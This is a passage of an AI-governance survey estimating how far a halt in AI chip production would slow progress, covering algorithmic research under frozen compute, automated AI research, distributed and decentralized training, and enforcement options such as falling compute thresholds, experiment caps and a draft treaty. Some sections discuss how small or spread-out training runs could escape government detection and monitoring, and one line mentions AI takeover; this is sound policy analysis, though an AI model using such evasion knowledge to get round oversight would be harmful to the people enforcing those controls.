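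Barnett found that limiting each project to either the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight H100s would have ruled out about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A hardware-only pause would restrict researchers far less than either cap, since it would leave them with millions of chips.

However, among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount rose 2.53-fold per year (95 percent interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the computing power of the hardware rose 2.14-fold per year. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, which would take those chips about five weeks at a third of their peak speed. The chip stock of January 2026 could support 15,000 such projects at once. Even if hardware needs kept doubling every year or so, the median project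 would not need all of a site as large as Colossus 2 until about 2038.

This is good evidence that a freeze would not stop algorithm research, but weaker evidence about how much it would slow that research. Published papers rarely describe failed experiments, which may have used much more compute than the successful ones. Barnett's figures also leave out most of the later work of checking that a method still helps in large models. That work matters because some methods, such as the new optimizers that Wen, Hall and Ma tested, lose most of their advantage in larger models. Half of the innovations also may not account for half of the progress, because Barnett's count gives the transformer the same weight as a minor change, and Sanderson and colleagues argue that the most valuable advances depend on compute.

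On the other hand, the researchers in Barnett's sample had little reason to conserve compute. With fewer chips, they could run smaller tests and abandon unpromising ones sooner. Barnett suggests that scarcity could also steer them toward methods that take less compute to develop and work best in smaller AI systems. Such methods would weaken a hardware-only pause the most.

### How people and chips combine

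Economists describe the problem with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. In a simple version for AI research,

effort = X^p × H^q

where X is experiment compute, H is the amount of human labor, and "effort" measures how much useful research gets done. The exponents p and q determine how much each input matters.

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model offers one set of values. Its makers, drawing partly on interviews and surveys of researchers, judge that 10 times as much experiment compute would yield about 2.5 times as much research effort, while 100 times as much coding labor would only double it. These figures imply that p = log 2.5 / log 10 ≈ 0.40 and q = log 2 / log 100 ≈ 0.15. Experiment compute has recently grown about threefold per year and labor about twofold, so research effort grows each year by a factor of

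3^0.40 × 2^0.15 ≈ 1.55 × 1.11 ≈ 1.7

With compute frozen, the first term becomes 1 and effort grows only 1.1-fold, about a fifth of its normal growth on a logarithmic scale.

These exponents are informal judgments. Nobody has measured what happens to an AI company's research when its compute or staff changes tenfold. The labor figure also covers only coding, and extra researchers with good ideas might help more than extra coding. If 100 times as much labor tripled effort, the freeze would leave 27 percent of the normal growth instead of 19 percent.

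Spending gives another way to set the exponents. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains that a company that buys its inputs efficiently will spend on each one in proportion to its exponent. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models, which suggests 0.33 for labor and 0.67 for compute. A separate estimate for OpenAI reverses these weights. The table applies all three sets to the same growth in compute and labor.

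| Basis for the weights | Compute exponent | Labor exponent | Normal growth in effort | Growth with compute frozen | Share of growth left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys and interviews | 0.40 | 0.15 | 1.7× | 1.1× | 19% |
| Share of development costs | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2.6× | 1.3× | 24% |
| Estimate for OpenAI | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.3× | 1.6× | 56% |

The effect of a freeze on research thus depends heavily on how much labor matters. All three rows also assume that companies would keep hiring at the same rate. They might instead hire more people because they could not buy chips, or fewer because investors had lost interest.

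### Why progress would fade gradually

More effort is necessary just to keep progress steady, because researchers find the easier improvements first. A standard formula for this is

g = k × effort / A^β

where A is the efficiency of current methods, g is its growth rate, k is a constant, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If effort stops growing, g falls as A rises. But it does not fall at once. On the first day of a freeze, researchers have as many chips as they had the day before, and methods still improve at the old rate.

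The survey-based exponents allow a rough estimate of how quickly progress would slow. If methods improve threefold per year while effort grows 1.7-fold, β must be about 0.49 for the formula to produce that steady rate. If effort then grows only 1.1-fold per year, progress slows as follows.

| Years since the freeze | Yearly gain at that point | Total gain from methods | Total gain without a slowdown |
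|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0× | 1× | 1× |
| 2 | 1.8× | 5× | 9× |
| 5 | 1.5× | 22× | 243× |
| 10 | 1.3× | 120× | 59,000× |

Over five years, the same chips would provide 22 times as much effective compute, compared with 243 times if algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year. In the earlier example of 15-fold yearly growth, effective compute would double about 23 percent as many times as usual during a five-year freeze, compared with 41 percent if research continued at full speed.

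The calculation assumes that new methods depend only on research effort. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the measured progress came from the growth of training runs. If so, the yearly gain would drop sooner than calculated.

The delay from a halt in compute growth also depends heavily on when the halt begins. In an informal run of the AI Futures Project's model, an AI system that can automate coding arrives in 2030 if compute keeps growing. If growth stops at the start of 2027, the system arrives in 2039. If growth stops at the start of 2029, it arrives in March 2031, about a year late, because companies would already own most of the chips they needed. The step from automated coding to superintelligence takes 16 months if compute keeps growing, about four years with the 2029 halt, and well over five years with the 2027 halt. These dates depend on one set of parameters, but in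 any model where progress depends on the stock of chips, a later halt should cause a shorter delay.

### A forecast based on task length

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach a similar conclusion from different data. They use the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A model with a one-hour horizon at 50 percent reliability succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

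OpenAI's compute grew at a similarly steady rate over most of this period. In the researchers' model, extra compute lengthens the time horizon by allowing larger training runs and by improving methods through more experiments. Ideas become harder to find, so methods improve steadily only if experiment compute keeps growing. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of compute.

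The researchers applied this rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, they would reach it seven years later than under the old trend. More demanding milestones would be delayed further because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown.

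A partial test used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which includes models of several sizes built with much the same methods. Within each family, the time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the forecasting model requires. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation, or 95 percent after a correction for how efficiently each model used its training text. The benefit leveled off slightly for the largest models, and including this in the forecast increased the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

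The scenario only slows the growth of compute, though, and a freeze would stop it. The proportional rule ignores human labor, so taken literally it implies that a freeze would eventually end all progress. An appendix accounts for labor, using the OpenAI estimate of 0.67 for its exponent. Halving compute growth then slows the time horizon's growth by 45 percent instead of 50. With the same figures, stopping compute growth completely would slow the horizon's growth by almost 90 percent, so the horizon would take about five years to double instead of seven months.

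That five-year figure describes the long run. Whitfill and colleagues treat the adjustment as nearly immediate, which is reasonable when inputs grow quickly. Under a freeze, the adjustment would take much longer, so progress in the first few years would be considerably faster than the long-run figure implies. The model also assumes that AI labor cannot replace scarce experiment compute.

### Stopping growth and cutting compute

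Some proposals would take compute away from researchers, not just stop them from getting more. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published a plan to shift chips from research to customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies record and classify every job their chips run, then publish the totals after an independent audit. Companies would then limit the share that goes to "capabilities R&D", which includes training better models, testing new methods, generating training data, and running AI agents that help with any of these. In the paper's example, a company starts with 64 percent of its compute going to capabilities R&D, 19 percent to serving customers, and 4 percent to research that does little to improve capabilities.

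Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They published quickly and are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to arrange a more lasting policy.

The cap would restrict research compute sooner than a chip freeze would. Cutting research's share of the company's compute from 64 to 15 percent would immediately remove more than three quarters of its research compute. If the survey-based exponent of 0.40 applies to all of this compute, research effort would fall by about 44 percent. But the company could still buy chips, and if its total compute grew 2.6-fold per year, the capped share would match the original research budget after about 18 months. A freeze would not reduce the research budget at first, but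 after that point it would leave researchers with less compute than the cap would.

Simulations with the AI Futures Project's model compare a company whose compute stays frozen with one whose compute drops to a tenth and stays there. The second company takes about six times as long to get from one capability milestone to another, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. The cut slows its experiments, its AI researchers and its final training runs. These simulations rest on the same kind of informal judgments as the production function, particularly about how strongly research depends on experiment compute.

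A hardware-only pause would leave companies free to move compute toward research, where they would also have to choose how to divide it between final training runs and experiments. Epoch AI notes that companies can keep enlarging their training runs for a year or two by giving them a bigger share of existing compute. A company that used 10 percent of its research compute for final training could raise that to 50 percent and train a model with five times as much compute. The share for experiments would then drop from 90 to 50 percent, which would reduce research effort by about a fifth under the survey-based exponent. The company would get a better model soon, but its methods would improve more slowly afterward.

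### AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips

So far, people have done the research, and their numbers grow slowly. If AI systems could do it, a company with a fixed number of chips could run more AI researchers each year as inference became more efficient, and newer ones might also be more capable. If they found better methods, the next generation would be more numerous and more capable still. This feedback loop could keep methods improving during a freeze, or even speed up their improvement.

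Whether it would depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the question with a more flexible production function:

speed = (½ × X^ρ + ½ × H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here speed is the pace of progress relative to today, X and H are compute and labor relative to today, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, scarce compute limits the speed to at most 2^(−1/ρ), even with unlimited labor.

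| ρ | Maximum speed on today's compute |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2× |
| −0.4 | 6× |
| −0.2 | 32× |
| −0.1 | 1,024× |
| 0 | No limit |

Estimates from the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Skeptics of an intelligence explosion have cited a study of American manufacturing that gives about −0.4. Forethought doubts that these figures apply to AI, because they come from cases where the ratio of labor to capital varied about twofold, while automated research could multiply labor by many thousands. The figures also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter. In a small survey, eight AI researchers guessed that a company whose researchers were all as good as its best one would progress about six times as fast as a company of median researchers. Forethought considers a value between −0.2 and 0 most likely.

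Another of its arguments is that researchers could run more of the experiments they need during a chip freeze as algorithms improved. If methods became three times as efficient, the same chips could run three times as many experiments on models of a given capability. This would help less if the useful experiments are the ones close in size to the largest training runs, which need no less compute as those runs grow. But algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past decade, even though the number of such experiments the world had enough compute to run fell because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply. During a freeze, that number would stop falling once the largest runs stopped growing, so this bottleneck might be no worse than before.

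Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer this question with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how each company changed its mix of compute and staff as chips became cheaper relative to wages. If a company buys far more compute when compute gets cheaper, compute and staff are probably good substitutes. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements (inputs that work well only together).

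The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute was 2.58, which suggests that AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. The second estimate replaced raw compute with the number of experiments close to the size of frontier training runs, each of which needed more compute as those runs grew. It was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more large experiments.

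The data are too limited to show which answer is right. They include only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always one third of training compute. The estimate cited earlier for OpenAI in 2024 instead implies that experiments used roughly nine times as much compute as final training. A constant ratio also means that the number of large experiments never changes in the data, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much. Tadepalli omits the bottleneck from a newer model of automated research and calls this an important restriction.

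Algorithm research could still speed up considerably during a hardware-only pause, even if there is a ceiling on its pace. At ρ = −0.4, abundant AI labor could make methods improve up to six times as fast as today until diminishing returns took hold. The AI Futures Project's model caps the increase in research effort from coding labor alone at 15-fold. In the worst case for a pause, effective training compute would grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year with no new hardware. Forethought puts the chance of this at 10 to 40 percent but calls the numbers very tentative.

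Automation would also make research more sensitive to any cut in compute, because the researchers would run on chips. Forecasters have informally guessed that a fivefold cut in compute would slow algorithmic progress twofold if humans did the research and about 3.5-fold if AIs did. The stock of chips when a freeze began would therefore matter more once companies had automated their research.

### How far companies had automated research by 2026

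AI systems were already doing a growing share of algorithm research in 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September, collects the main evidence. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic put the figure at roughly four times in its report on the Claude Mythos Preview model. Its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In July, OpenAI announced that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

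None of these figures measures how much research itself has sped up. Workers may misjudge their own productivity, and more code does not always lead to more discoveries. The 100-fold increase must have started from a share of 1 percent or less. On benchmarks of AI research, recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but failed most complex debugging tasks.

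The paper also estimates how strong the feedback loop would have to be for progress to accelerate without growth in human labor or compute, which is close to the situation in a chip freeze. Each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make research at least 15 percent more productive. The gains reported since the arrival of coding agents suggest about 9 percent per point, though the return seems to be rising. The calculation is very rough, partly because companies do not publish how much they spend on AI labor for research.

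At a return of 9 percent, the loop would not keep progress accelerating on frozen hardware, but it would reduce the slowdown. In the paper's model, each efficiency gain leads to another 9/15 as large, and so on. The gains add up to 1 / (1 − 9/15), or 2.5, times the progress that growth in human labor would support alone. This assumes that AI help remains equally useful when experiment compute stops growing. If experiments become the bottleneck, the return would fall below 9 percent and the multiplier would shrink.

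AI may also speed up only some kinds of research. Agents do best on tasks where they can check results with little compute, such as making code run faster. This tuning soon reaches a limit, so the paper predicts "growth spurts", in which automated research advances quickly until it hits a part of the problem where AI helps less. Testing a new model design takes more compute than testing faster code, so a freeze could make these spurts end sooner.

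Progress appears to have sped up recently. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) report that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph of pretraining loss over time that shows "remarkable acceleration" over the past year or so. Larger training runs also lower the loss, so the graph alone does not show how much of the acceleration came from automated research. But it suggests that estimates from before 2025 may understate how fast methods would improve in the first years of a freeze.

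Some proposals would weaken the feedback loop directly by delaying the use of new models for research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests this in the AI Futures Project's model and finds that 60 days would postpone superintelligence by about four months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has committed to would postpone it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) tentatively rates caps on research compute as equal to such waits or slightly better. It recommends using both if politically possible, because a cap slows research immediately and a wait has more effect in the long term.

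## Training runs spread across existing clusters

Once chip production stops, a developer's largest possible training run depends on how many existing chips it can connect. Splitting a run among several sites raises the limit from the number of chips at the biggest site toward the total the developer can get. In December 2025 the largest data centers each held about 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2 percent of the world's stock, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Colossus 2, with 1.5 million, would hold about 4 percent of the stock projected for the start of 2027.

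No single developer could use the whole stock. Five American companies held 71 percent of it at the end of 2025. If they keep that share, they will own an average of about 5.5 million H100-equivalents each by the start of 2027, or 3.7 times the capacity of Colossus 2. A company that used all its chips in one run could sustain fivefold yearly growth for about ten months longer than it could with Colossus 2 alone. The practical gain would be smaller, because the company would have to take chips away from its customers and its experiments. Even the whole world's stock would add only about two years.

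*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways of spreading a training run. In distributed training, one organization coordinates a run across several distant data centers, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, many independent contributors pool their chips over the internet. Both use much the same techniques, but the big companies own millions of chips, while decentralized runs have so far used hundreds.

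### Fast links between large data centers

The usual way to split a run among sites is data parallelism, in which every site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of each batch of training data. The sites then average the corrections they calculate and all apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. They must do this at every step, so slow links would leave the chips idle.

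Very fast cables can make it practical to train one model across distant sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical run over 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber. The sites would draw 10 gigawatts and perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, roughly 100 times as much computation as Grok 4's run. Each training step would need almost five seconds of computation. If each link carried 6 million gigabits per second, the sites could exchange updates for a model with 72 trillion parameters in about 220 milliseconds, so the run would take at most 5 percent longer than at a single site. Each link would have 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

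A halt in AI chip production would not stop companies from laying such cables. Finding the chips would be harder, since the run would use the equivalent of about 10 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the stock projected for the start of 2027. Companies have already distributed training on a smaller scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby data center buildings, and in 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

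Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus when they can get enough power for one. Extra links can fail, the software is more complicated, and cables that cross state lines need many permits. A freeze would weaken this preference, because the chips would already be scattered and a company would have to dismantle working data centers to bring them together.

### Training with less communication

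Developers without dedicated cables have to send less data between clusters. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, ordinary data parallelism would take about eight days to exchange a single update for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, and about 5,000 years for the whole training run.

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", that greatly reduces this traffic. It works in rounds:

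1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for many steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with and sends the difference to the others.
4. The sites average these differences and use the result to update the shared starting weights, from which the next round begins.

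The average difference is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θ_m)

where M is the number of sites, θ stands for the shared starting weights, and θ_m for the weights at site m when the round ends. Subtracting Δ from θ would simply average the copies. Douillard and colleagues got much better models by adding momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates into the new one.

They found that sites could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. Communication would still take ten years in the home internet example, so later methods also compress the updates by storing each number less precisely or sending only the largest changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) did both and shrank each update more than 146-fold. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, also sends the model in pieces at different times while training continues, so the links carry a steady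 flow of data instead of occasional bursts.

### What the savings cost

The copies drift apart between exchanges because each learns from different data, and averaging them does not fully correct this. In 2025, Charles and colleagues published scaling laws for how the loss grows with the number of copies. Epoch AI calculates from these laws that using eight copies instead of one is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so a developer needs 1.5 times as much to get an equally good model. If the pattern held for 10,000 copies, the developer would need about six times as much.

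Spreading a training run across existing clusters would still be worthwhile under a hardware freeze. M equal sites would provide about M^0.8 times the effective compute of one site, so eight sites would provide 5.3 times as much and 10,000 would provide about 1,700 times as much. With eight sites, the loss compared with perfect scaling is about 1.5-fold, which sets a developer back about four and a half months when methods improve threefold per year. Companies that can afford fast cables between sites avoid this loss because their copies of the model stay synchronized.

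Compression has a drawback too, because it removes some detail from each update. To limit the damage, each site keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to later updates. The overall loss in performance seems modest so far. INTELLECT-1, a model that Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024, performs about as well as a conventionally trained model from around the same time that used a similar amount of compute. Nobody has publicly tested the most aggressive combinations of these methods on a very large model.

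Memory is a harder limit for small sites, because DiLoCo requires every site to hold the whole model. Lidin and colleagues expected each contributor to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which rules out nearly all home users. The alternative is to give each participant only a few of the model's layers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) divided a model into seven stages, and participants passed intermediate results from one stage to the next. This requires constant communication, but the researchers compressed the intermediate results about 100-fold. The method also suits large models, because doubling a model's width quadruples the computation but only doubles the data sent between stages. Memory would rarely prevent a company with thousands of chips at every site from spreading a run across them.

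### Old, idle and failing chips

The original DiLoCo makes every site wait for the slowest one. This would become a bigger problem during a freeze, because runs would mix chips of different ages and more chips would break down. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush et al., 2026) removes the need to wait. A central program merges updates from whichever groups of chips have finished, gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, and lets the others catch up later.

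With eight groups, the method matched standard training for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. The researchers also simulated a system of 1.2 million chips in which each chip failed about once a year, which meant a failure somewhere in the system roughly every 26 seconds. The method kept the system productive 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for standard training that could drop failed chips and continue. The researchers used only thousands of real chips, so the result for 1.2 million depends on how realistic the simulated failures were.

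Another test combined two generations of Google's TPU chips, with the slowest group 18 percent behind the fastest, and then varied the speeds further. The chips stayed busy all the time, compared with 84 percent of the time when every group had to wait for the others. But merging updates as soon as the first group finished lowered the model's average score on image tests from about 38 to 26 percent. A short grace period, which let more groups finish before each merge, recovered most of that loss and raised the score on text tests slightly above that of the version in which every group waited.

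Idle chips can also speed up training. In a test with a small model, the researchers quadrupled the number of groups at intervals to simulate chips becoming free at night. Training took 62 percent of its normal time, compared with 80 percent when standard training used the same extra chips. During a freeze, a company could similarly train at night on chips that serve customers by day.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model, far smaller than frontier models, across four regions of the United States. The sites were connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centers can provide. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization. The improvement is largest where links are slow, so this result is little evidence of how the method would compare with conventional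 training over dedicated fiber.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread than pretraining because most of the work is generating attempts, which separate machines can do with little communication, even using a version of the model that is a few updates old. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines, and generating attempts took four times as much compute as updating the weights. But Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than the model it started from, though they could not tell whether decentralization was the cause.

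### Public runs over the internet

The table compares the compute used in four decentralized pretraining runs with Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The compute figures use the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 8,300× as much |
| Consilience, first run | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1,700× as much |
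| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 1,100× as much |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 19,000× as much |

Covenant-72B was the largest training run of its kind when Lidin and colleagues published it in March 2026. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants did, though no more than 20 contributed to any one update. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were busy almost 95 percent of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, was 82 percent.

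Covenant-72B is roughly level with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67 percent on MMLU, a general knowledge test, against 66 percent for Meta's model, but did worse on several tests of common sense. It used a little over half as much compute, but Lidin and colleagues also had better training text than Meta did three years earlier, so the comparison doesn't show that decentralized training is efficient. Consilience scored only 24 percent on MMLU, about what random guessing would produce.

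Pluralis-8B is much smaller but more surprising, because most of the 330 machines that trained it were consumer GPUs on ordinary internet connections. Avraham and colleagues recorded machines joining 669 times and leaving 607 times in 40 days. The run processed 63 percent as much text per unit of available computing power as a conventional system of H100s would have, and the model learned almost as well from that text as one trained in a single data center.

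### How large internet runs could become

Decentralized training has grown quickly from a tiny base. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in the largest decentralized projects has risen about 600,000-fold since 2020, or 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI does not expect bandwidth to prevent this, but doubts that decentralized developers will gather enough chips this decade.

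It uses two older networks to estimate how many they might gather. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. At that speed, it could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to the training of GPT-4 and about a 25th of Grok 4's. The comparison is generous, since AI training needs much more communication than protein simulation. Bitcoin suggests a higher limit. The computers and buildings used to mine it are worth about $30 billion, which would pay for a gigawatt AI data center and a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

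Folding@home is a better guide than Bitcoin to what could happen during a freeze, because its volunteers mostly contributed computers they already had. Bitcoin miners bought specialized machines, but during a freeze, anyone who wanted to buy a gigawatt's worth of AI chips would have to get them from existing owners. Higher prices for computing would also give volunteers a reason to rent out their chips instead of donating computing time.

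Consumer graphics cards are a possible exception. Knaan Harpaz's moratorium covers accelerators for data centers that train models, so factories could presumably keep making the gaming cards that most Pluralis-8B contributors used. Compute for decentralized training could then keep growing while the stock of data center chips did not. Krueger's plan to close the most advanced factories would restrict this growth much more.

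Better methods would also make a small network more capable. If the compute needed to match an existing model fell threefold per year, a network as fast as Folding@home could match Grok 4 after about three years. If it fell tenfold per year, this would take about 17 months. Drift among thousands of copies would add a delay, which would be about 20 months at the slower rate if the sixfold penalty applied. These networks are therefore more likely to spread existing capabilities than to produce the most capable models.

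### Which controls still work

A distributed run still needs a company with very large data centers, and governments can apply rules to that company wherever it puts the chips. Kryś and colleagues expect such companies to stay ahead of decentralized developers because the companies can run any method those developers invent on far more hardware. Spreading a run changes how developers can use chips without reducing how many they need, so they conclude that export controls on chips remain useful. They suggest that governments also consider memory speed and the networking equipment inside servers when setting the controls.

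Compute thresholds are more fragile because a government may not notice that a run has crossed one if several cloud providers each see only part of the work. Kryś and colleagues recommend stronger identity checks on cloud customers and better monitoring of workloads, and note that providers would have to share information. Rahman (2026) finds that large runs spread across small sites look feasible at a higher cost, and recommends countermeasures.

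A decentralized run could also be harder to stop, because a true peer-to-peer network would have no organization in charge and no obvious place for a government to intervene. Kryś and colleagues knew of no fully decentralized training system in 2025, and the largest runs of 2026 still had central points of control. Pluralis-8B used a single gatekeeper program to admit contributors, and Covenant-72B used a validator to select whose updates to include.

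Some proposals would restrict research on distributed training, but controls built into the chips would work wherever the chips were. The inference-only chips in Krueger's hardwired pause could not generate attempts for reinforcement learning with an unapproved model, though they could still generate training text with an approved model. A hardware-only pause includes no such chip controls.

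## Proposals to pair a fabrication pause with research limits

A halt in chip production leaves researchers free to find better methods, so existing chips can do more every year. Governments that wanted a long pause could rely on the halt alone and accept that it would become less effective. They could also lower a legal limit on training as methods improve, limit the compute used for experiments, or restrict the research itself. The table compares these options, each combined with a fabrication pause.

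| Design | What still erodes it | What governments must monitor | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication pause alone | All progress in methods, on every existing chip | A few chip factories and their suppliers | Trillions of dollars; fewer chips for science and medicine |
| Falling training threshold | The same progress, which forces the limit down to ever smaller groups of chips | Every cluster big enough to break the current limit | Monitoring that reaches universities, small firms and eventually consumers |
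| Cap on experiment compute | Methods that take few chips to test | What each large chip owner runs | Audits of company workloads; slower commercial research |
| Research limits | Secret projects, and research by AI systems | Researchers, code and experiments as well as chips | Restrictions on science and speech; surveillance |

A fabrication pause alone is the easiest design to check, which is the main reason Knaan Harpaz gives for it in *We need a hardware moratorium now*. Harpaz also thinks a moratorium already in force would put governments in a stronger position to negotiate wider agreements, so it could be a first step toward one of the stricter designs.

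### Thresholds that fall over time

The obvious remedy for a training limit that weakens over time is to keep lowering it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel meet regularly to adjust the limit. The panel would base its adjustments on models that reach a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than any earlier model. The EU's AI Act is a possible legal model because it lets the European Commission update the Act's compute threshold without full approval from the Parliament.

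Under this method, the limit would fall only after someone had trained the more efficient model. Today's tests are also imprecise, so Al Ramiah and colleagues want a substantial safety margin. *How to Catch a GPU* lists four proposals that would ban training above a fixed limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it would take more than six years to make up that thousandfold difference. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would allow a training run with twice the compute of Grok 4's.

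A lower limit also means monitoring smaller groups of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* divides enforcement into three tasks: preventing banned uses of monitored chips, getting new chips into monitored buildings, and finding hidden chips. As the limit falls, the search for hidden chips fails first. The first two tasks remain fairly effective, though costs rise as more owners become able to break the rules.

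A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of 2,000 square meters. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container. One program for spotting data centers in satellite images recognized every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Electricity records don't make small sites easy to find either, because somewhere between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers worldwide draw more than a tenth of a megawatt.

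Sales records are more useful. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and the survey's guess is that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. Governments could not rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate that undisguised sites become hard to find below 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones.

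A fabrication pause would make the search easier because, if no new chips can reach hidden sites, governments need to search thoroughly only once, at the start. But as the limit falls, they would have to search again, because a cluster that was too small to matter in the first search may be large enough to break the rules a few years later. Research limits could slow the fall, but the survey leaves estimating by how much to future work.

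### Caps on experiment compute

A cap on experiment compute would slow the discovery of new methods without requiring anyone to decide which ideas are dangerous. Larsen and Dean propose one version, which would limit the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. Such a cap works best on large companies that governments already know about.

Small projects could escape research limits. About half of the innovations in Barnett's study of past research needed less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 2026). Even MIRI's strict draft treaty would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Its drafters estimate that 16 of these chips could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, 250 times the compute used for the transformer's published experiments.

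Larger tests are harder to hide. Scher cites AI engineers who find that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in larger ones. A researcher with a few hidden chips could find promising ideas but would struggle to learn which were worth using, especially if the most valuable methods depend on scale. A cap would also become more effective over time if the compute used to develop a typical innovation kept growing.

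Inspectors would still have to tell forbidden experiments from permitted work. Scher suggests software that looks for patterns in a chip's power draw and memory use. This might distinguish training from inference, but most realistic rules would allow some training and forbid the rest, and permitted and forbidden training could produce much the same patterns.

### What the MIRI draft would forbid

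*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, contains the most detailed set of research limits. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and either could veto decisions by the technical body running it. The agreement would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

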